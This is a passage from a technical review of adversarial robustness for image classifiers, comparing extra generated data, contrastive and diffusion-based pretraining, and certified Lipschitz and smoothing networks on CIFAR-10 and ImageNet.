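The label error comes from mistakes by the ordinary model that assigned the labels, and the generator error comes from differences between generated and real inputs. Without an attack, unlimited inputs from a perfect generator only teach the learner to reproduce the ordinary model that labeled them, so there is no gain. As the attack gets stronger, the label error falls further below the risk of adversarial training without extra data. With a perfect generator and unlimited samples, the generator error is zero, so the extra data help under attack.

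This prediction agrees with the results of Carmon et al., who found that extra photographs helped adversarial training far more than standard training. The memorization explanation leads to a similar prediction, because overfitting harms adversarial training much more than standard training.

The main theorem doesn't resolve the information puzzle, because it assumes that the generator is independent of the labeled data. Xing and colleagues dealt with a generator fitted to the same data in a separate example. The inputs are Gaussian, and the generator's designer knows that coordinates far apart are almost uncorrelated. Let a measure how quickly the correlations fall off with distance. The squared error in the estimate of Σ is then of the order

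$$\frac{d}{n_1}\ \text{ without this knowledge}, \qquad n_1^{-2a/(2a+1)}\ \text{ with it}$$

With d = 1,000, n₁ = 10,000 and a = 1, these are 0.1 and about 0.002, ignoring constants. In high dimensions, the generator term becomes negligible compared with the label term. Plain adversarial training has no simple way to use the knowledge about correlations, but it can train on samples from a generator that uses it. This is a more realistic version of the rounding example and the clearest proof that a generator can help without seeing new data.

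The theory also covers poor generators. Adding a few of their samples can reduce random error by more than the bias they introduce, but the bias dominates when many are added. This matches the results with Gaussian images, which helped most when they made up 20% of each batch and did harm above 50%. Giving the generated examples a lower weight limits the bias, and with the best weight, adding more of them always helps.

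Xing and colleagues tested weighting on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars. They used 1,000 labeled images and added unlabeled ones, half of which showed other classes. The table gives average accuracy under attack over ten runs.

| Extra images | Equal weights | Weight adjusted during training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| 18,000 | 86.2% | 87.7% |

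The adjusted weight did about as well as the best fixed weight found by a search that took much longer. The extra images were real photographs, so the experiment supports the advice on weighting but not the explanation of why generated images help.

The biggest limitation is that the models are simple. Linear regression with many more examples than dimensions doesn't show the robust overfitting that generated images prevent in deep networks, and nobody knows which of a diffusion model's assumptions correspond to the fading correlations. Later theory is closer to deep learning. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) studies problems in which the number of dimensions grows with the number of labeled examples. In its simulations, the two-stage method does better than adversarial training on the labeled data alone when there are many dimensions per labeled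 example. Xing's *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* extended the analysis to two-layer neural networks.

### Easier images and simpler features

Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason for the benefit. They cite an earlier finding that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this may lead the network to learn simpler features.

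Their evidence comes from WRN-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the features each network computes just before its final layer and used PCA to rank the directions in which these features vary. They then kept only the top K directions, passed the reduced features to the final layer, and measured accuracy for each K.

| Training | Components needed for 99% of clean accuracy | Components at which robust accuracy is highest |
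|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 14 | 9 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |

Robust accuracy rises and then falls as more components are kept, which suggests that attacks make particular use of the less important directions. The network trained only on original images needed 14 components to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, five more than were best for robust accuracy. With generated images, the network needed only 11, which was also the best number for robust accuracy, so it no longer depended on directions that made it easier to attack.

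The numbers are small, and each comes from a single kind of network on one dataset. Ten equally separated class centers span nine dimensions, so both networks were already close to a very simple arrangement. On ImageNet, the group found a related effect with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's features using a few simple components at a time. The autoencoders were more accurate when the network had trained with generated images.

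However, robustness does not require simpler features. When the same group trained networks to imitate a diffusion model's internal features, without any generated images, the number of components needed for clean accuracy rose from 14 to 42, and robust accuracy improved. The lower number seen when training on generated images may therefore be a side effect and not the cause of the benefit.

Easy images are not enough either. Gowal and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 only on a million BigGAN images and another only on a million DDPM images. They tested each model on new images from its own generator and on CIFAR-10.

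| Generator | Robust accuracy on its own images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | about 95% | 43.34% |
| DDPM | about 64% | 58.43% |

BigGAN images were far easier to classify robustly, perhaps because they are so similar, but training on them helped the network much less with real images. If ease were the main factor, the ranking would be reversed. Wang's group varied the number of sampling steps and showed that image quality also matters when the generator stays the same. Huang and colleagues presented their doubt as a direction for further research and did not test it directly.

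### Experiments that would separate the explanations

These explanations are hard to tell apart because a better generator's images usually cover more of the real distribution, vary more, and are easier to label correctly. The experiments below would change one of these factors at a time.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | Take two equally large sets from one generator, one close to the training images and one further away, with equal realism and label accuracy | The more distant set gives higher robust accuracy |
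| Variety | Train on Gaussian images without their labels, using only the label-free part of TRADES, and vary their number | The gain remains without labels and grows with the number of images |
| Labels | Train on the original images alone, with the standard classifier's class probabilities as targets | This gives much of the gain without any generated images |
| Generator's assumptions | Train generators of different designs on the same images, and test their samples at several perturbation budgets | The design changes the gain even when variety and label accuracy are equal, and the differences grow with the budget |
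| Ease | Sort one generator's images by how easily a fixed robust classifier handles them, keeping realism and variety equal | The easier half gives higher robust accuracy |

Another experiment would measure how far generated images can replace new data. Researchers could train a generator on half of CIFAR-10, then train classifiers on that half plus either samples from the generator or the other 25,000 photographs. By the data-processing inequality, only the photographs can add information about real images. If a large number of samples raised robust accuracy as much as the photographs did, the classifier would be limited by how well it uses its data. If the photographs raised it much more, the classifier would be limited by how much information the data contains.

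## Pretraining on unlabeled images and borrowing features

Robust self-training needs a label for every extra image, even if a machine assigns it. An alternative is to learn features from unlabeled images first and use labels only afterwards. The network's encoder turns an image into a list of features, and a small classifier turns those features into a class. Pretraining sets the encoder's weights, and fine-tuning then fits the network to the labeled data.

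Standard linear fine-tuning freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its features for clean images. Adversarial linear fine-tuning does the same with attacked images. Adversarial full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates the whole network through adversarial training. Standard linear fine-tuning shows most directly how much robustness comes from the pretraining.

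### Contrastive learning and its loss

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognize that two altered versions of a picture come from the same picture. The trainer takes each image in a batch and makes two views of it with random crops, flips and color changes. The network turns every view into a vector z. The loss for one view is

$$\ell(x,x^+) = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau\big)+\sum_k \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k^-)/\tau\big)}$$

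where z and z⁺ are the vectors for two views of the same image, and each z⁻ belongs to a different image. Sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the two views of one image are close together and far from all other images.

The contrastive loss doesn't use class labels, so an attacker doesn't need them. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) ran PGD on this loss, changing a view t(x) of an image so that the network would confuse the image with a different one.

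For example, take τ = 0.5 and only two other images. If the matching view has a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0.2 and raises one of the others to 0.8, the loss is 1.64. Training then minimizes the worst case, as in ordinary adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(t(x)+\delta,\; t'(x)\big)\Big]$$

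Kim's method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), also adds the attacked view to the clean loss as a second match for t(x).

Contrastive learning without adversarial examples gives almost no robustness. A ResNet-18 pretrained with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, had 91.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.63% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. With RoCL and standard linear fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues measured 83.71% clean accuracy and 40.27% under attack. Adversarial linear fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack to 47.69%, more than the 44.50% they got from plain adversarial training with labels.

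These PGD figures overstated RoCL's robustness. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) evaluated RoCL with AutoAttack and reported a robust accuracy of 26.12% after standard linear fine-tuning, compared with 46.23% for supervised adversarial training.

The contrastive loss also treats every other image as different, even when it shows the same class. In a CIFAR-10 batch of 512 images, about 50 others share the class of any given image. According to *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023), experiments have linked contrastive learning's vulnerability to these false negatives, and one remedy is a version of the loss that uses labels to treat images of the same class as matches. But this version can't replace adversarial training. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a network trained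 with it on clean images had 94.05% accuracy on clean images and 0.08% under PGD.

### Separate normalization for clean and attacked images

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced ACL, a method that adds two contrastive losses, one for a pair of clean views and one for the same pair after both are attacked. Its main technical change is to use separate batch normalization parameters for clean and attacked images while sharing the convolutional weights. Batch normalization rescales each feature by its mean and spread, and these statistics differ so much between clean and attacked images that a single set of parameters suits neither.

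After adversarial full fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached 52.82% accuracy under PGD with separate normalization parameters for clean and adversarial images, compared with 40.10% with a single set. In another test, Jiang and colleagues froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on clean images, and varied only which set of normalization parameters the network used. The network had 91.02% clean accuracy and 0.20% accuracy under attack with the clean set, compared with 79.76% and 30.31% with the adversarial set.

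Pretraining improves robustness mostly when it includes adversarial attacks. Under the same PGD test, a fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached 49.36% accuracy without pretraining, 49.97% after clean SimCLR pretraining and 52.82% after adversarial pretraining with ACL. The gain was smaller for a larger network, WRN-34-10, which went from 55.46% to 56.72%.

### Attacking the whole image

In RoCL and ACL, the attacker changes a heavily cropped and recolored view, but at test time the attacker changes the whole image. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) corrects this mismatch with AdvCL, which keeps two clean augmented views and adds the attacked original image as a third. A fourth view contains only the image's high frequencies, which capture its edges and fine texture.

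AdvCL also prepares the encoder for classification. It uses a separate network, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, to compute features for the training images, and groups the images by those features with k-means. Each image's cluster serves as its pseudo-label for an additional adversarial training loss during pretraining.

Attacking the original image was the most important change. With standard linear fine-tuning, it raised accuracy under PGD to 50.19%, from 42.48% with attacks on both augmented views. The high-frequency view added only 0.26 points, and the cluster labels accounted for about 1.6 points of the final 50.45%.

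PGD again exaggerated the advantage over supervised training. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, AdvCL beat supervised adversarial pretraining by 6.05 points under PGD (50.45% against 44.40%) but by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack (42.57% against 42.22%).

Results conflict on whether the ImageNet network is needed. In the PGD tests by Fan's group, cluster labels from a network pretrained only on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the same robust accuracy, 50.10%. When Luo and colleagues made a similar substitution, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.57% to 37.46%. Clean accuracy also fell by more than 7 points in their version but only half a point in the original, so differences in implementation probably explain part of the disagreement.

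### Weakening the augmentation over time

Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation. Heavy cropping and recoloring can make pictures of two different cats look alike, which helps the encoder group images of the same class. But Luo and colleagues found that the same augmentation harms robustness in two ways.

Strong augmentation makes the training images unlike the test images. By a standard statistical measure, the gap between the two sets was six times as large as with the mild augmentation used in supervised adversarial training. Strong augmentation can also make classes inseparable. With mild augmentation, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, so changes of 8/255 to each can't make them identical. With strong augmentation, the smallest distance between images from different classes is close to zero, possibly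 because some crops are entirely black or white.

A constant medium strength was only a partial solution, with a robust accuracy of 41.79%. Luo's method, DynACL, instead starts with strong augmentation and weakens it in steps:

$$s(t) = 1-\Big\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor\cdot\frac{K}{T}$$

Here s is the strength in epoch t, T is the total number of epochs, and K is the length of a step. With K = 50 and T = 1,000, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 epochs. As it drops, weight in the loss shifts from the clean views to the attacked views.

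DynACL++ adds a short second stage that clusters the encoder's own features and trains with TRADES, using the cluster numbers as labels. The second stage alone raised robust accuracy from ACL's 37.62% to 43.24%, the schedule alone raised it to 45.04%, and both raised it to 46.46%. Pretraining took about 30 hours on one consumer GPU, slightly less than ACL and less than a third as long as AdvCL.

DynACL also avoided robust overfitting. Its robust test accuracy was still rising after 2,000 epochs, while a supervised network lost 12 points over a long training run.

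### Robust accuracy with all labels and with few

The table gives AutoAttack results from Luo and colleagues for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Pretraining | Standard linear | Adversarial linear | Adversarial full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL, CIFAR-10 only | 37.46% | 37.28% | 48.58% |
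| AdvCL, with ImageNet network | 42.57% | 42.54% | 49.97% |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% |

The methods differ by 20 points when the encoder stays frozen, but by less than 6 after full fine-tuning, where the best one beats the supervised baseline by only 1.58 points. Fan and colleagues measured similar values for full fine-tuning, 49.77% for AdvCL and 49.27% for ACL, but their supervised baseline was weaker, at 46.19%.

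Apart from the ImageNet network in AdvCL, every method in the table pretrained on the same 50,000 images that it later used with labels. The results therefore show how well an encoder can learn without labels, but they don't measure how much it would gain from a million new images.

Pretraining is much more useful when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues combined it with pseudo-labeling on CIFAR-10. They pretrained an encoder on all the images with ACL, fine-tuned a copy on the few labeled ones, and used this copy to assign pseudo-labels to the rest. They then ran adversarial training on all the data, starting from the pretrained encoder. The next table compares this procedure with UAT++, the combined method from Uesato's group, and the same kind of procedure using DynACL++. Luo's group reported the figures and had no AutoAttack result for UAT++.

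| Method | 1% of labels, PGD | 1% of labels, AutoAttack | 10% of labels, PGD | 10% of labels, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 30.46% | – | 50.43% | – |
| ACL | 50.46% | 45.65% | 50.01% | 45.47% |
| DynACL++ | 51.30% | 46.95% | 53.00% | 48.56% |

ACL pretraining added 20 points to accuracy under attack when 1% of the labels (about 500) were used, but made almost no difference with 10% (about 5,000). It helped with 500 labels mainly because it improved the pseudo-labels. A classifier trained from scratch labeled 37.67% of the training images correctly, while one that started from the ACL encoder labeled 86.73% correctly. Uesato's group had reached 47.7% under a similar attack with 1,000 labels and no pretraining, so the large advantage may be limited to fewer than 1,000 labels, although the networks were different.

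The same pattern appears on STL-10, which has few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. Luo and colleagues measured robust accuracy there of 29.21% for supervised adversarial training and 47.21% for DynACL++ with a linear classifier.

### Supervised pretraining on ImageNet

Pretraining can also use a large labeled dataset with different classes. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) shrank ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels and adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on them with their 1,000 class labels. They then fine-tuned the network adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 5 epochs. Compared with adversarial training from scratch, pretraining raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

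The pretraining images did not have to show the target classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment with a smaller network, accuracy under attack fell by only 1.04 points. The features also transferred without full fine-tuning, since adversarially training only the last layer gave 46.6% accuracy under attack. Pretraining without attacks, or with attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, did not give substantial robustness.

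The 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 overstates the value of the extra images, because the network trained from scratch had overfitted badly, reaching 100% accuracy on attacked training images. Under AutoAttack, the pretrained network scores 54.92%, barely above the 54.37% that Wang's group got from the same architecture with early stopping and no extra images. Wang's group also used other newer training settings, but the comparison suggests that the 2019 gain came partly from brief fine-tuning, which left little time for overfitting.

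### Frozen features from a diffusion model

A diffusion model's network has to compute informative features to remove noise from images. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, asked whether these features are already robust. They added noise to each image, passed it once through a frozen unconditional diffusion model, and took the features from a middle layer. They trained a small classifier on those features without adversarial training.

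One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, which used an attention layer, had 81% clean accuracy and 46% under AutoAttack, which would be remarkable for so little training if true. But the same classifier scored only 33.4% under APGD, the adaptive version of PGD. APGD is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under APGD when both tests use the same images and a deterministic classifier.

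This classifier adds new random noise to the image for every prediction, so an attack that works for one sample of noise can fail for the next. This makes the classifier look more robust than it is. When Huang and colleagues attacked it with gradients averaged over many samples of noise, a technique called expectation over transformation, its robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%.

They also tested a linear classifier on diffusion features with the noise held fixed. It resisted small perturbations better than a standard network, but it was far less robust than an adversarially trained one at the usual perturbation budgets. Diffusion features are therefore mildly robust at best, and a classifier that uses them still needs adversarial training.

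### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

Huang and colleagues used diffusion features as a training target instead. During adversarial training, they rewarded the classifier for computing features similar to those of a frozen diffusion model:

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(p(h(x')),\; h_D(x_t,t,y)\big)$$

L_AT is the adversarial training loss, here TRADES. The classifier computes its features h from the attacked image x′. The diffusion model computes its features h_D from the class label y and x_t, the original image with a little noise added at level t. A small network p translates between the two sets of features, and sim is again cosine similarity. The classifier therefore has to recover what the diffusion model computes from the original image, using only the attacked one.

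The group set λ to 1.2. Training took about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet. Predictions require no extra computation, because only training uses the diffusion model and p.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without alignment | Robust accuracy with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
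| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Clean accuracy also rose in every row, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the gain in robust accuracy was modest when training included generated images. With a million of them, alignment helped about as much as doubling the number of epochs, which gave 63.96%.

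On ImageNet, the gains from alignment and generated images are nearly additive for ConvNeXt-B. Alignment alone added 2.4 points, generated images alone added 4.9, and both together added 7.0. For ViT-B/16, generated images lowered ℓ2 robustness, but adding alignment reversed the drop, raising accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 50.75% to 55.81%.

The benefit of alignment depends heavily on the target model. Huang's group replaced the diffusion model with a classifier of the same design, trained on equally noisy images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 62.62%, below the result without alignment, so noisy inputs alone can't explain the benefit. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model, added only 0.25 points, compared with 0.74 for the EDM model trained on CIFAR-10.

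Training on ImageNet collapsed within a few epochs when the targets were features from DINOv3, CLIP or MAE, three widely used pretrained models, even when the group reduced λ to 0.1. DINOv3 weights were still a good starting point for the classifier, so the best use of a pretrained model may differ between models. The group did not determine which properties make a good target.

The group also fine-tuned the diffusion model's own encoder adversarially, without generated images. The encoder reached 55.76%, about 2 points less than the aligned WRN-34-10, and each epoch took 35% longer.

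### When to pretrain and when to add images

Contrastive pretraining is the better first step when only a few hundred labels are available. Pseudo-labeling depends on an accurate first classifier, and a few hundred labels are too few to train one from scratch. The strongest results in this case came from doing both, using the pretrained encoder to assign the pseudo-labels.

Pretraining also works with images outside the target classes. Carmon's group gained almost nothing by pseudo-labeling random photographs, whereas Hendrycks's pretrained network did almost as well without related classes in its pretraining data. Pretraining can also save work across several tasks, since many small classifiers can share one robust encoder. Fan and colleagues tested an AdvCL encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and found that it reached 34.70% robust accuracy on STL-10 after full fine-tuning, but only 25.74%,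 about 9 points less, when they froze it and trained just a linear classifier.

With tens of thousands of labels, more images of the target classes usually help more than pretraining does. The best contrastive method improved a fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 by 1.58 points, to 50.54%. Sehwag's group got 53.1% from a ResNet-18 trained only on a million DDPM images, and Wang's group gained 9 points by adding a million EDM images to the training of a WRN-28-10. If relevant photographs are available, robust self-training can use them without training a generator. Otherwise, a class-conditional diffusion model trained on the labeled images is the better choice, and its features can also serve as an alignment target with little extra computation.

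Combining the methods makes sense on large datasets of full-size photographs. The best ImageNet result above came from a network that started from DINOv3 weights and was trained with both generated images and alignment. Alignment helps most when no good starting weights are available. It added 2.2 points to a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch, but only 0.65 to one that started from DINOv3.

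## Training certified networks with extra images

A certificate proves that no permitted change to an image alters the classifier's decision, so a stronger attack cannot invalidate it. Extra images also raise certified accuracy, although the networks whose certificates take the least computation fit even their original training data poorly.

### What a certificate guarantees

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. If a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate only guarantees that changes within the certified radius won't alter that answer. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly and its certified radius is at least as large as the budget.

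Most of the results below use an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14 for pixel values from 0 to 1. This is small by the standards of adversarial training. The usual ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, so the ℓ2 length of the change can reach 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, about 12 times the ℓ2 budget. Certified accuracy at the ℓ2 budget therefore can't be compared directly with AutoAttack accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget.

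### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a certified one by taking a vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the most frequent class has a vote share p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

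where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32, or about 82/255.

The formula uses the shares over all possible noise, but a finite vote only estimates them. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that the true share is at least 99.93% at this confidence, which limits the radius to about 0.80. The vote also means that every prediction takes a lot of computation. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images for this reason.

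### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The other main route gives a certificate without random sampling, from a single pass through the network. A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the image by a distance r moves its list of class scores by at most L·r. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2·L·r. If F_A is the highest score and F_B the second highest, the decision cannot change within

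$$r = \frac{F_A(x)-F_B(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For example, if L = 1 and an image's top two scores are 0.50 and 0.20, the radius is 0.30/1.41 = 0.21, or about 54/255. The image counts as certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on L. In an ordinary network this bound is so large that the certificates are useless. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 has a score gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the gap disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

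Designers usually get L = 1 by making each layer's weight matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves lengths. They also train with a loss that rewards large score gaps, because when L = 1, small gaps give small certificates.

### Extra images for smoothing

A smoothed classifier is only as good as the underlying network's answers on noisy images. Carmon and colleagues therefore replaced the attack in the TRADES loss with random noise, which they call stability training:

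$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)}\,D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)$$

They trained a WRN-28-10 this way with σ = 0.25, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with their 500,000 pseudo-labeled photographs added. The photographs raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on the ℓ2 radius. At a radius of 0.435, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. An ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255, so the certified accuracies at that radius also hold for that ℓ∞ budget.

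The paper reports a 10-point improvement over earlier smoothing results. About half of this came from the unlabeled photographs, and the rest came from a better network, better settings and the new loss. As with adversarial training, the method needed few labels. A certified network trained with 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the unlabeled photographs beat one trained on all 50,000 labeled images without the photographs.

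*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents SmoothAdv, a method that attacks the smoothed classifier itself during training. The paper also combines SmoothAdv with pretraining and with unlabeled images. Hu and colleagues list two sets of CIFAR-10 results for SmoothAdv without saying how they differ, but the higher set most likely comes from the version with extra data. The gap is 7.5 points at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 (74.9% against 67.4%) and only 1.3 points at a radius of 1.0 (39.6% against 38.3%).

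Diffusion models can also be used in smoothing without adding training images. *DiffSmooth* (2023) uses a diffusion model at test time to remove noise from the image before classification. The denoised image is close to the original with high probability, so an existing classifier can handle it. Any gain comes from the denoising and is not evidence about training on generated images.

### Generated images for deterministic certificates

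In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained four existing network designs with the EDM images from Wang's group. LOT and GloroNet are convolutional networks that certify robustness to ℓ2 changes, while SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net use mostly fully connected layers and certify robustness to ℓ∞ changes. Each batch contained 30% original and 70% generated images. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the largest LOT and GloroNet models and for the two ℓ∞ designs.

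| Network | Budget | Epochs | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 600 | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 2,400 | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1,600 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |
| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3,000 | 39.72% | 41.23% | 40.35% | 41.32% |
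| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 6,000 | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |

Every design improved, but SortNet's 5.28-point gain in the last row overstates the benefit of the generated images. The gain is about 2 points over the best SortNet trained without them. When SortNet has only the original images, it needs dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

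The gains level off at about a million generated images. Over 2,400 epochs, GloroNet draws 84 million generated images, so with a set of one million, it trains on each image 84 times. Even so, increasing the set to 10 million images added only 0.06 points. Adversarial training, by contrast, still benefited from more than 5 million images in long runs.

Training LOT for 600 epochs instead of 200 raised its certified accuracy from 67.47% to 69.05% when the training set included 5 million generated images. Without those images, accuracy fell slightly with longer training, from 64.53% to 64.39%.

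The levelling off is hard to reconcile with a result that Brau and colleagues cite. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a million extra images, which is more than four doublings, should add over 20 points, several times what any network in the table gained. Either a generated image helps much less than an original one, or these networks are too small to benefit from so many.

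### Underfitting and overfitting

Generated images prevent robust overfitting in adversarial training, but Altstidl's certified networks showed little of it even without them. In every run, certified accuracy at the best and last epochs differed by less than half a percentage point.

The networks still did better on training images than on test images, and a larger gap predicted a larger benefit from generated images. In 3,000-epoch runs without generated images, SortNet's gap in clean accuracy was 4.16 points with dropout and 12.89 without it. Adding generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 1.60 points with dropout and up to 4.27 without it. The generated images nearly closed the gap in every design.

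Hu and colleagues emphasize the opposite problem, that the limit on L leaves these networks too little capacity to fit even CIFAR-10. They argue that a network uses much of its capacity to memorize outliers and borderline images. Generated images are easier on average, so mixing them in frees capacity for a more robust decision boundary. Their evidence is that training accuracy rises faster on generated images, but they did not vary difficulty separately from the number of images.

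These two accounts are compatible, since a network can fit its training set poorly and still fit it better than it fits new images. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because Hu's network did worse with generated images alone than with a mixture.

### Separating data from capacity

Hu and colleagues started from LiResNet, a convolutional network whose training already included generated images, and changed one thing at a time. The figures are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

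| Change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| LiResNet with generated images | 70.0% |
| Add eight large fully connected layers | 73.4% |
| Use orthogonal weights in the layers just after the convolutions | 74.5% |
| Use orthogonal weights with a shortcut connection in the eight new layers | 75.6% |
| Improve the generated images and their share of each batch | 78.1% |

Larger and better layers account for 5.6 points and the improved images for 2.5. This breakdown understates the importance of the images because every row already includes some extra images. Without them, the final network reaches only 69.2%, which is 8.9 points lower. Extra images added only 2.9 points to Altstidl's GloroNet, a smaller network of the same family. The two groups used different training settings, but the comparison suggests that certified networks with more capacity gain more from extra images.

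In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) made orthogonal layers cheaper. They build each weight matrix from a smaller matrix V whose entries can take almost any values:

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

Multiplying by W reverses the part of the input that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the input's length stays the same. Earlier methods such as LOT approximate orthogonality iteratively, which takes more time and memory and can leave errors. Lai and colleagues also proved that a network with low capacity cannot achieve large score gaps on all its training images. Their loss therefore stops rewarding gaps that are already large.

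Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled certified networks much further in *LipNeXt*. Their optimizer keeps the weight matrices almost exactly orthogonal at every update, and the network shifts features between neighboring positions instead of using convolutions. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the network from Lai's group, on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 72/255 | ℓ2 108/255 |
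|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

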